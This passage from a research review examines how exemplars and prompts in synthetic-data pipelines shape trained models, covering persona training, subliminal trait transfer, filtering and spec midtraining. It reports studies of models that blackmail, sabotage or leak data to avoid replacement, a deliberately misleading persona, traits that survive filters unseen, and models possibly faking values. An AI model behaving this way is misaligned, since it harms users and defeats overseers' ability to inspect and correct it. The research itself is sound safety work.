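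The documents probably explain much of this stability. Each record takes its content from a different human text, and the exemplars mainly determine which texts the program finds and how the generator rewrites them. Ziegler and colleagues ran two other methods with the same three sources of exemplars. At 25,000 records, the standard deviation of the scores across sources averaged 1.57 points for CRAFT, 3.53 for Evol-Instruct, which rewrites examples to make them harder, and 4.31 for SELF-INSTRUCT. A pipeline that gets its content only from the exemplars and the generator is more sensitive to the choice of exemplars.

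Using 32 examples instead of 8 raised accuracy in biology from 74.3% to 79.9%, but changed the results by less than a point in medicine, common sense and summarization. More data generally helped, but student models did worse with 25,000 synthetic recipes than with the small set of examples. The researchers suspect that the search had run out of close matches, so later records were less like the examples.

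In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, better coverage of a student model's weak skills seems to have helped more than imitation of good examples. The paper compared several kinds of synthetic data on four reasoning benchmarks, with three small students. Few-shot synthesis, in which the generator writes new records from a few examples, raised their average scores by only 0.1 to 0.5 points, and SELF-INSTRUCT raised them by 0.3 to 0.5. Human data added about one point. The paper's own method, which identifies the skills a student lacks and generates problems for those skills, added nearly two points for the two Qwen students.

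### Fewer exemplars, narrower data

Diversity is easier to measure than quality, and one recent experiment isolates the effect of the number of examples. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write variations on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. They varied the number of original problems but kept the size of the generated dataset constant, so GPT-4.1 wrote 999 variations on each problem when they used 0.1% of the originals and nine when they used 10%.

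Their measure compares the generated records with a reference set, using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In the simple case of $n$ generated records $u_i$ and $n$ reference records $v_j$, with $d$ as the distance between two embeddings, they calculate

$$N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_j d(u_i, v_j), \qquad M = \min_\sigma \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(u_i, v_{\sigma(i)}).$$

$N$ is the average distance from a generated record to its nearest reference record. $M$ is the average distance when each generated record must be paired with a different reference record, under the best pairing $\sigma$. Fidelity is $e^{-N/\kappa}$ and diversity is $e^{-(M-N)/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average distance within the reference set. A thousand variations on one problem about trains might all be close to some reference problem, so their fidelity would be high. But most of them would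 have to be paired with distant reference problems, so their diversity would be low.

Diversity scores rose with the number of original problems and had a correlation of 0.973 with student accuracy across seven datasets. Fidelity had no significant correlation with accuracy. Students trained on one variation of every original problem did better than students trained on the originals, so using synthetic text did not in itself lower accuracy.

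The number of records generated per exemplar therefore matters a great deal when the generator has to stay close to each exemplar. This result may not apply to the company's 20,000 answers, because a list of 20,000 different requests would supply variety that the exemplars lack. The answers could still share the same approach, with the same kind of opening and the same attitude to risk, and a measure of subject matter would barely detect this.

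Examples can also make synthetic text more like real text. Ren, Du and colleagues (2025) observe in *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching* that generators tend to leave out the typos and unfinished sentences that people write. For a set of film reviews with a vocabulary of 13,000 words, a prompt that specified only the category produced data with a vocabulary of 1,000. Their method repeatedly selects real examples that differ from those it has already used, and has the generator describe their style and content before it writes. This raised the vocabulary to about 7,900 words and brought the data much closer to the real reviews.

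The advantage didn't hold for the other two datasets, news articles and Amazon reviews. In the paper's table of distances, the simple prompt came closer to the real text on both, although the paper says its method always aligned best. The gains for trained classifiers were also modest. On the film reviews, accuracy rose from 92.5% with real data alone to 93.3% with the best synthetic data added. A changing selection of real examples also differs from a fixed handful, which can't represent the variety of a whole dataset.

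### Proportions and bias

Recasens and colleagues come closest to measuring how much the output changes for a given change in the exemplars. They gave four open models 20 to 80 example rows of personal data, such as race, gender and income, and had them generate new rows. They varied the share of examples that belonged to one group and counted how often that group appeared in the output. The relationship was nearly linear for all four models, and steeper with more examples.

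They describe the generated data as a mixture,

$$D_G \approx (1-\alpha_k)\,D_0 + \alpha_k\,\Phi(D_P),$$

where $D_0$ is what the model would generate without examples, $D_P$ is the distribution of the examples, $\Phi$ is the way the model reproduces it, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of the prompt when it has $k$ examples. Suppose a model would by itself make 10% of the people in a table Black, and 60% of the examples are. If the model copies the examples' share exactly and $\alpha_k$ is 0.8, the generated share is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60%, or 50%. These numbers are invented, and Recasens and colleagues use the formula as a way of thinking rather than estimating $\alpha_k$ directly. It fits the Bayesian account of exemplars as evidence that competes with a prior.

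The models also copied relationships between columns. When more of the women in the examples had high incomes, more of the generated women did too, while the share of generated men with high incomes stayed near 50%, as in the examples. One model reproduced a pattern that raised the incomes of Black women and white men and lowered those of white women and Black men. Anyone who checked the data only by race or only by gender could miss this pattern. The largest model tested, with 70 billion parameters, followed the relationship between gender and income most closely.

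This evidence is clear, but it doesn't directly apply to five exemplars of conversation. A table row isn't generated in response to a request, so only the examples and the model's tendencies determine its contents. In SELF-ALIGN, three of the five exemplars decline a question in whole or in part, but we wouldn't expect the generator to decline 60% of all requests, because most requests don't resemble those three. Recasens and colleagues also drew new examples every ten calls, so their prompts together contained many more examples than a fixed set would.

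In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) asked whether the generation method affects gender bias. They used a half-billion-parameter model to write professional biographies in two ways. In three-shot generation, the prompt contained three human-written biographies, which changed at each step. In seeded continuation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography. The three-shot biographies were about as varied in vocabulary as the human-written ones, but differed from them more in content than the continuations did.

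They then trained the model on its own biographies, generated new ones and repeated this five times. The bias gap in the table summarizes how differently the model recognizes men's and women's professions. MMLU is a general knowledge test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

| Round | Three-shot: bias gap | Three-shot: MMLU | Continuation: bias gap | Continuation: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
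| Human data | 13.18 | 42.1% | 13.18 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 16.36 | 40.6% | 15.84 | 42.0% |
| 2 | 18.82 | 38.8% | 15.37 | 39.5% |
| 3 | 15.64 | 29.2% | 15.90 | 35.5% |
| 4 | 13.93 | 26.9% | 20.37 | 33.8% |
| 5 | 13.45 | 24.6% | 19.38 | 32.1% |

With three-shot generation, the gap between men and women widened quickly and then returned almost to its starting value. By the fifth round, the model scored no better than chance on MMLU and had become worse at recognizing professions in general, which may be the only reason the gap narrowed. When Proskurina and colleagues trained a fresh model in every round, MMLU scores fell much less and the three-shot gap was still 18.90 at the end.

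Neither method was consistently less biased. The comparison is also uneven, because on average nearly half of each continued biography was human text. The experiment shows that bias can grow when a model trains on its own output, even if the prompts contain human examples. But we can't tell from it how different examples, such as three biographies of female engineers, would have affected the results.

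### Values

Researchers have measured fairly well how exemplars affect format, diversity and simple proportions, but there is much less evidence on how they affect values. The swap tests by Honovich and colleagues and by Ziegler and colleagues scored student models on tasks, and neither recorded whether changing the exemplars changed which requests were refused or which positions were expressed in the generated data.

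Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, measured values in a model's answers rather than in a dataset. They used 237 statements from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, each with a gap and two possible words to fill it. One was "Religion is _ to me", with the options "important" and "unimportant". They put five other statements before each test statement, each completed with the majority answer of a particular country.

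The first test used the tuned version of Llama 3 8B and the majority answers from the United States. Without examples, the model did not always give the American answer for 117 statements. With five examples chosen for similar wording, it gave that answer more often for 73% of these, less often for 18%, and equally often for the rest. Shuffling the examples did not change the 73% figure. Random examples worked less well. With four other models, similar examples improved the answers for between 51% and 70% of the statements.

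Some of the improvements could be chance, since the researchers sampled only about ten answers per statement and selected statements on which the model had already done poorly. But most improvements removed 80–100% of the error, which is too much for chance to explain. A more serious limitation is that they didn't test statements the model already answered as the majority did, so they would have missed any harm the examples did there.

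The examples also closely resembled the test questions. In one case, the examples expressed no confidence in the press, the banks or parliament, but complete confidence in the courts and the police. The model then completed a statement about confidence in the government with "no". Its explanation distinguished the courts and police from the other institutions. In a few other cases, the only reason it gave for agreeing was that the earlier statements had agreed. Five examples can change a model's answers to related survey questions, but Choenni and Shutova doubt whether the change would carry over to ordinary conversation, where values are usually implicit.

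A generator that writes conversations is such a case. The company could test it by writing two versions of one exemplar, in which a user asks whether to tell a dying grandfather that the family has sold his house. In one version, the assistant advises telling him and gives a reason. In the other, it says that only the family can decide. The two answers should have the same length, tone and layout, so that they differ only in whether the assistant takes a position. If the swap changes only answers about family and illness, its effect is local. If the generator also stops giving opinions on loans, job offers and tattoos, that one answer has changed the assistant's persona throughout the dataset.

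## Does the influence last once the exemplars are removed?

If the exemplar about the dying grandfather made the generator more likely to give opinions, the student can learn this tendency only from the 20,000 answers, because it is never given the exemplars.

Most of the influence is easy to see. If the answers average 62 words and 81% of them recommend something, a student that learns to predict them will write in much the same way. Dromedary even reproduced an exemplar's grammatical mistake. But the training loss applies equally to patterns that no reader would notice. If a prompt makes some words slightly more probable, a student trained on thousands of the resulting records can learn that difference. Since 2025, researchers have found that a model can even acquire a trait from text unrelated to that trait.

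### A persona from ten written statements

AI companies use character training to give their assistants a personality, but they have published few details about how. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They wrote constitutions for 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a "misaligned" one that hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner. Each constitution has about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They trained these personas into three small instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B).

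For every statement, they also wrote several user requests that would bring out the trait, and Llama 3.3 70B expanded these into a longer list by few-shot prompting. The hand-written requests are therefore exemplars, but they affect only what the imaginary users ask. No sample answer shows what a loving or sarcastic reply looks like. Because the persona comes entirely from the written statements, the experiment shows how well a prompted persona lasts after the prompt is removed, but not whether a persona that came from exemplars would last as well.

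GLM 4.5 Air, a model from another developer, served as the teacher. It answered the requests with the constitution in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The model in training answered the same requests without a constitution. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Let $y^+$ be the teacher's answer, $y^-$ the student's own answer and $\pi_0$ the student before training. Apart from two smaller terms for stability, the loss is

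$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ was 0.1. The loss falls as the teacher's answer gains probability relative to the student's, so training concentrates on whatever distinguishes the two. Much of that is the persona, but some of it is the ordinary difference between GLM and, say, Llama.

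Next, with the constitution back in its prompt, the student wrote about itself. It answered ten prompts 1,000 times each, including one that asked for a long Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then removed the constitution and fine-tuned the student on all 12,000 transcripts. In one biography, the nonchalant version of Llama explained its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles. Those principles restate the constitution, so the training data still contained its rules in the student's own words. SELF-ALIGN's records, by contrast, didn't include its rules.

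### What the trained models kept

To measure a persona without asking the model to describe itself, Maiya and colleagues gave it two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. It then answered an ordinary user's request, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had chosen. From 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, the researchers calculated Elo scores, the rating system of competitive chess. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing trait $i$ over trait $j$ is

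$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}},$$

where $R$ is a trait's score, so a lead of 400 points means that the model chooses that trait ten times as often.

Training raised the scores of the intended traits and lowered those of their opposites, although the constitutions describe only the traits the developers want. The "loving" constitution and one about the flourishing of humanity both made arrogance less common. The model trained with the flourishing constitution put more weight on ethics and was less inclined to flatter, while the one trained with the loving constitution was gentler. Two similar texts in the generator's prompt therefore led to measurable differences in the students' character after the texts were removed. This is close to the swap test of values, which nobody has run on exemplars.

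The three models also became more alike. At the start, Qwen tended to choose methodical and formal traits, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was excitable and even anxious. After training with the loving constitution, the average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87, so the student's original persona evidently mattered much less. But all three students had learned from GLM's answers, and GLM also judged their traits, so they may partly have converged on GLM's idea of a loving assistant. A second teacher would have helped to separate the constitution's effect from GLM's influence.

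Maiya and colleagues then tried to break the personas by adding instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 requests. A small classifier guessed which of the 11 personas had produced each answer. When the persona came only from a system prompt, the model often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity as it writes, preserved the persona much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained models kept their personas best on average. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer, and the trained model wrote the second after the user said "Tell me more". The table shows how well the classifier recognized the persona in the second answer, where 1 is perfect.

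| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| With the 12,000 transcripts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

In Anthropic's 2021 experiment, the distilled model was at best about as good as the prompted one, whereas here the persona held up better when it was trained into the weights than when it was prompted. But a classifier can recognize sarcasm from its tone, and tone is easier to teach than judgement. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own voice. The misaligned persona is better evidence that training can change the substance of answers. It lowered Llama's score on a set of science questions from 59% to 42%, probably because its constitution calls for plausible but misleading information. Some changes of this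 kind were unintended, since Qwen's score on TruthfulQA also fell by about seven points with each of the two benevolent constitutions.

Some of the original model's habits persisted after preference training. Before training, Llama's haiku were nearly always about winter or moonlight. The Llama trained to be humorous still wrote about snowflakes after preference training, and began a haiku with "My thoughts are popcorn" only after training on the transcripts. Maiya and colleagues did not then train their models for other purposes, so their tests don't show whether a persona survives further training. Anthropic studied that question for reinforcement learning in 2026.

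*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a later extension, found large differences between models. It measured how often models made the choice that is best under a standard formula for risk aversion. With the best constitution, Gemma-4-31B went from almost never making that choice to making it nearly as often as the prompted teacher on all three main sets of questions. On Qwen3.5-9B, no constitution raised the rate for medium stakes much above its starting point.

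### Owls in the numbers

In all these cases, someone who read the training data could have identified the persona. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues removed that possibility in a study first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They told a model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded the 23% to 38% of outputs that weren't well-formed lists. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it for its favourite animal in fifty different ways. It chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

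Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. It also occurred with computer code and written-out mathematical reasoning. Students of a broadly misaligned teacher model became misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and added politicians. When asked for a favourite politician, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary number lists, and in about 78% after training on lists from a teacher that favoured Trump. Yet the lists looked ordinary. A simple classifier could hardly tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists, scoring 0.53 where guessing gives 0.50.

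### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed on only if teacher and student started from the same model, or from models that behaved very similarly. They also proved a result that helps to explain this. In outline, let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and let $\delta$ be the small change to them that gave the teacher its trait by lowering some loss $L_T$, such as the loss on sentences about loving owls. For any input, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\delta$. A student that takes a small step towards those outputs changes its weights by

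$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The student's step never points away from the teacher's. Because $\delta$ is a direction that lowers $L_T$, the student's step can't raise $L_T$ either, even if the input is a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix in place of $J^{\top}$, and its step could point anywhere.

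The proof assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through a small change in its weights. A prompt doesn't change the weights, but Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that prompting acts much like activation steering. They calculated the average shift that a prompt such as "You love cats" causes in the model's internal activity. When they cancelled this shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, its students picked up almost no preference for cats. Fine-tuning on numbers written with the shift intact gave the student a similar shift, and undoing that removed more than half of its new preference.

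This also explains why some traits don't transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the shift directly to the model didn't make it name the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either. Different models also represent the same concept by different shifts. When the researchers added a trait's shift to the model OLMo, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written with that trait.

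*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues found the transfer depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. If training skips those tokens, most of the effect disappears. Each record may therefore contribute very little, and the student needs thousands of them.

### How fragile the effect is

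Much of the evidence from open models depends on one method of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and trains a small addition to them,

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where the rank $r$ limits how complicated the addition $BA$ can be and $\alpha$ sets its size. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. With ranks that were too low or too high the effect weakened, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in any of three models. However, some of the strongest results of Cloud and colleagues came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how that service trains models. It is therefore hard to say how much of this applies to a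 large company's post-training.

The effect also depends on the test context. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's usual system prompt. The student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 13% with an empty one, not much above the original model's 9%.

Even under favourable conditions, the results vary. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in the model Ministral 8B, and their Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals. Training can also favour a related answer over the one the teacher preferred. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much the probability of each of 30 related answers rose. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the probability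 of "green" more than that of "emerald", and in 75% of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred.

### When a model trains on its own output

The data generator and the trained model start from exactly the same model in SELF-ALIGN, which trained LLaMA on its own answers, and in Anthropic's 2021 context distillation of its largest model. In *Open Character Training*, the transcripts meet this condition but GLM's answers don't. Maiya and colleagues cite subliminal learning as one reason for having each model write about itself. Alpaca and other pipelines in which a stronger model from a different family writes the data don't meet the condition.

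However, number lists are a poor stand-in for an assistant's answers. Gisler and colleagues ran a closer experiment, using GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences they supplied. One model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and another rechecked a large sample. Since the researchers had fixed the meaning, the teacher could influence only the wording.

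Paraphrases of sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes, still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11, compared with paraphrases by a teacher without the prompt. The effect was only two or three points for elephants and wolves, and for owls it was too small to distinguish from chance. In a second version, the teacher prompted to love dolphins paraphrased insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures," and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. A generator's persona could therefore in principle reach the student even through answers whose content the company had dictated.

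Two studies followed a trait through a series of models, each a fresh copy of the same original trained on its predecessor's output. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained each model on filtered numbers from the one before. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. Its student did so in 56% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21%. With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving teachers. Testers who looked only at those answers would have concluded that the trait was gone.

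Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, used visible traits instead, and their models answered questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, much like the company's. With enough data, a mystical, effusive persona lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing stronger. With very little data, results were erratic. A superstitious persona that started from 24 example answers grew stronger in some runs, while one that started from 26 had almost vanished by the sixth round. Traits grew reliably only when the researchers used preference training and kept training the same model each round instead of starting afresh.

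In these experiments, the teacher got its trait from an instruction or from fine-tuning, and its prompt contained no worked examples. If Blank and colleagues are right, the hidden part of an exemplar's influence would pass to the student only to the extent that the exemplar acts like a single steering vector. An exemplar that makes the generator franker on every subject might act this way, but one that leads it to recommend a doctor for insomnia and not for a quarrel with a flatmate is less likely to.

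Using a different model as the student reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found substantially weaker transfer between models than within one. But in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every mention of the name from its output. A Gemma student trained on 100,000 of these records ranked GPT first when asked which model it was. Removing names leaves other clues in place, so the student may have relied on patterns that aren't specific to Qwen.

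### What a filter can and cannot remove

A filter can remove anything its author can describe, so its success with visible habits depends on how good the description is. If the company dislikes "As an AI language model", a line of code will delete every record that contains the phrase, and the student will seldom use it. A rubric can catch answers that recommend seeing a doctor for no good reason.

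Filtering works much less well for traits that the records don't state. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that removing the name of a preferred thing from the training targets did not remove the preference. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested a stronger filter on records from an AI agent that favoured destructive actions. After a keyword filter, a language model read the remaining 1,200 records and found only one more to remove. The student models' rate of destructive actions was 42% with the extra check and 36% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that tracing the trait back to individual records doesn't reliably solve the problem either.

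Intervening in the teacher helps only partly. *A balloon effect* (2026) identified and neutralized the internal components through which a teacher leaked traces of its trait into its output. Most of the visible traces disappeared, but the students still learned about half as much of the trait as before. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports more success with a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming the student's performance on the intended task.

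Sometimes a filter stops a trait only because it leaves too little data to learn from. Two of the teachers that Vo and colleagues trained kept writing words instead of numbers, and the filter discarded about 98% of their output. The researchers continued the series from one of these teachers, and its successors showed no sign of the trait.

A filter can also add influence of its own. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way of choosing preference data with a hidden purpose. Let $s$ be a prompt that asks for a trait such as flattery. A model gives each pair of answers to a request $x$ the score

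$$w = \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x, s)}{p(y^- \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)},$$

which measures how much the prompt increases its preference for the better answer. The researchers selected 25,000 pairs out of 740,000 this way, without changing a word of them. Students from several model families became more inclined to flatter after training on the selection. The company's filter does something similar if the model that applies its rubric also has the exemplars in its prompt, since it will favour the answers that the exemplars make more probable. Scores can have this effect even when the student writes all the text itself. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students that trained only on their own outputs still took on a hidden trait of the model that graded them.

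The company therefore can't tell what the student has learned just by reading the records. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generator itself for unwanted traits and keeping track of which model wrote which data. The company can also have the generator answer the same 20,000 requests without the exemplars, and train a second student on those answers. It should then ask both students the same questions, with and without the system prompt from training. If only the first student gives its opinion on tattoos, the exemplars are probably the reason.

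## Do examples work better than written reasons?

A student that gives its opinion on tattoos has learned something from the company's frank answers, but those answers don't show exactly what it learned. In the job exemplar, the assistant advises a user with low savings not to leave yet. An assistant that values candour would write that answer, and so would one that always prefers the safer option. The difference only shows when a user with two years of savings asks about leaving a secure job to open a bakery, where the candid assistant might say yes and the cautious one would say no.

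Any small set of examples has this weakness, because many different values could have produced the same answers. The company could add exemplars that rule out the values it doesn't want, or write down its reasons. Several groups compared examples with written reasons in 2026, though mostly in the student's training data rather than in a generator's prompt.

### One set of examples, two values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) isolates the problem with training chats in which an assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things or because they like American things. The researchers wrote a model spec for each explanation and trained a separate copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about each spec. They call this stage midtraining because it comes between pre-training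 and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

The model trained on the affordability documents later preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The other model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

In Bayesian terms, the documents changed the prior odds of the two values. The chats gave little evidence for one value over the other, because both values predict them about equally well. More chats of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

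The chats still had an effect. Models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not on the cheese chats, showed the new values less strongly. The example chats apparently made the assistant act more often on the reason the documents gave for the preferences.

### From cheese to self-preservation

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a more serious problem, agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In their test, a model handling a company's email reads that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The spec for this experiment explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single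 exchanges in ordinary chat, which look very different from the test.

| Rate of misaligned behaviour | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

For Qwen2.5, the documents produced most of the improvement. For Qwen3, demonstrations alone produced 40 of the 47 points of improvement, but these demonstrations already contained reasons, since the assistant in them reasons before answering.

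The researchers then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations for a similar result. But with the largest sets of demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment without the documents. Enough examples can therefore make up for missing documents, at least on a test this easy to saturate.

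In a LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of its authors explained that the agentic tests used models that were already assistants, to see whether the method would help production models. Normally, the model is trained on the documents before it has an identity. The reader who raised the point worried that a model with an existing identity might only pretend to have certain traits for now, because it concludes that its developers want to see them. A low misalignment rate can't rule this out.

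### Rules, subrules and explanations

A spec can include more reasons or more specific rules. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added an explanation of the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into enough subrules to match the second in length. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

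Both longer specs reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. They also reduced "policy misuse", where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

Explanations may have done better here because a model can excuse a violation more easily by finding a gap between two subrules than by arguing away the purpose of a rule. But subrules are not examples, though they are more specific than the original rules. A worked case about an AI facing replacement would also have shown how to weigh one rule against another, and none of the three specs tested that.

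### Teaching Claude why

Three days after Li and colleagues published their results, Anthropic released *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to stop Claude from blackmailing engineers, sabotaging research or framing people for crimes in fictional scenarios. These scenarios are called honeypots because each tempts the model with an unethical way to achieve its goal. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned behaviour across the three tests after different kinds of fine-tuning.

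| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, answered with an added instruction | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

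Filtered honeypots lowered the rate by only seven points, which is surprising because the assistant resisted a temptation very similar to those in the test in each of the roughly 10,000 transcripts. The result was even worse when the researchers filtered the transcripts with the model that scores answers in Anthropic's ordinary training.

They then added an instruction to the generator's system prompt and removed it before training. The best version, three sentences long, tells the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to act openly and within society's rules, and to object to unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. This is context distillation with a principle in the prompt, and it reduced misalignment to about 3%.

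The assistant's actions were equally good in both sets of transcripts, since the filter had removed the bad ones, but its reasoning differed. In a printed example without the instruction, most of its analysis is about its goals and a rival system's failings before it rules out sabotage. In an example with the instruction, it considers its duty not to falsify records, then plans to document the problem and object through the proper channels. Repeating part of the comparison with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset gave similar results, so dataset size doesn't explain them.

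Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. That fits their results, but the successful data still consists of demonstrations. The instruction improved what the demonstrations showed, and it may also have changed the assistant's tone or how it described itself.

### Advice instead of temptation

In the advice dataset, the user faces a dilemma and the assistant helps. This data looks much less like the test than honeypots do, but 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, was trained on honeypots. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

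To create the advice data, Claude derived principles from the constitution and invented situations to test them. It then drafted and revised a user's message, and answered it with an instruction to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude then read the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Without this last step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Skipping the revision of the users' messages instead raised the rate only to 2%. An instruction at the drafting stage was not enough for the advice data, though it had worked well for the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they expect newer models to be able to combine some of the steps.

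The appendix includes many of the prompts. They contain written guidance and the text of the constitution, but no worked conversations or sample stories. The more specific guidance discourages system prompts that begin "You are", bans common surnames such as Chen and Miller, and includes a reminder that real users rarely introduce themselves by name. The post omits the prompt that lists document types.

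The researchers generated fictional stories about well-behaved AIs without exemplars, even though they used a base model. They gave it the constitution, a sentence introducing a story by Claude that embodies the constitution, and a title, so the most probable continuation was such a story. Written principles can therefore guide a capable generator in producing a large dataset, but the post doesn't report a version with exemplars, so we can't tell whether a few good ones would have improved the data.

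One advice conversation, which the researchers chose at random, shows what a generator may do when it has only principles. A security architect at a power company asks how much of the grid an automated defence should be able to disrupt without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and the architect suggests 20% or 25%. Claude says it shouldn't recommend a number, because it doesn't know the grid and the decision belongs with the operations teams, executives and perhaps regulators. It then gives a long, thoughtful analysis and offers to discuss it further.

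Anthropic may want that manner for a power grid, but a company that wants frank advice about flatmates might need a sample answer to prevent it there.

### When other training follows

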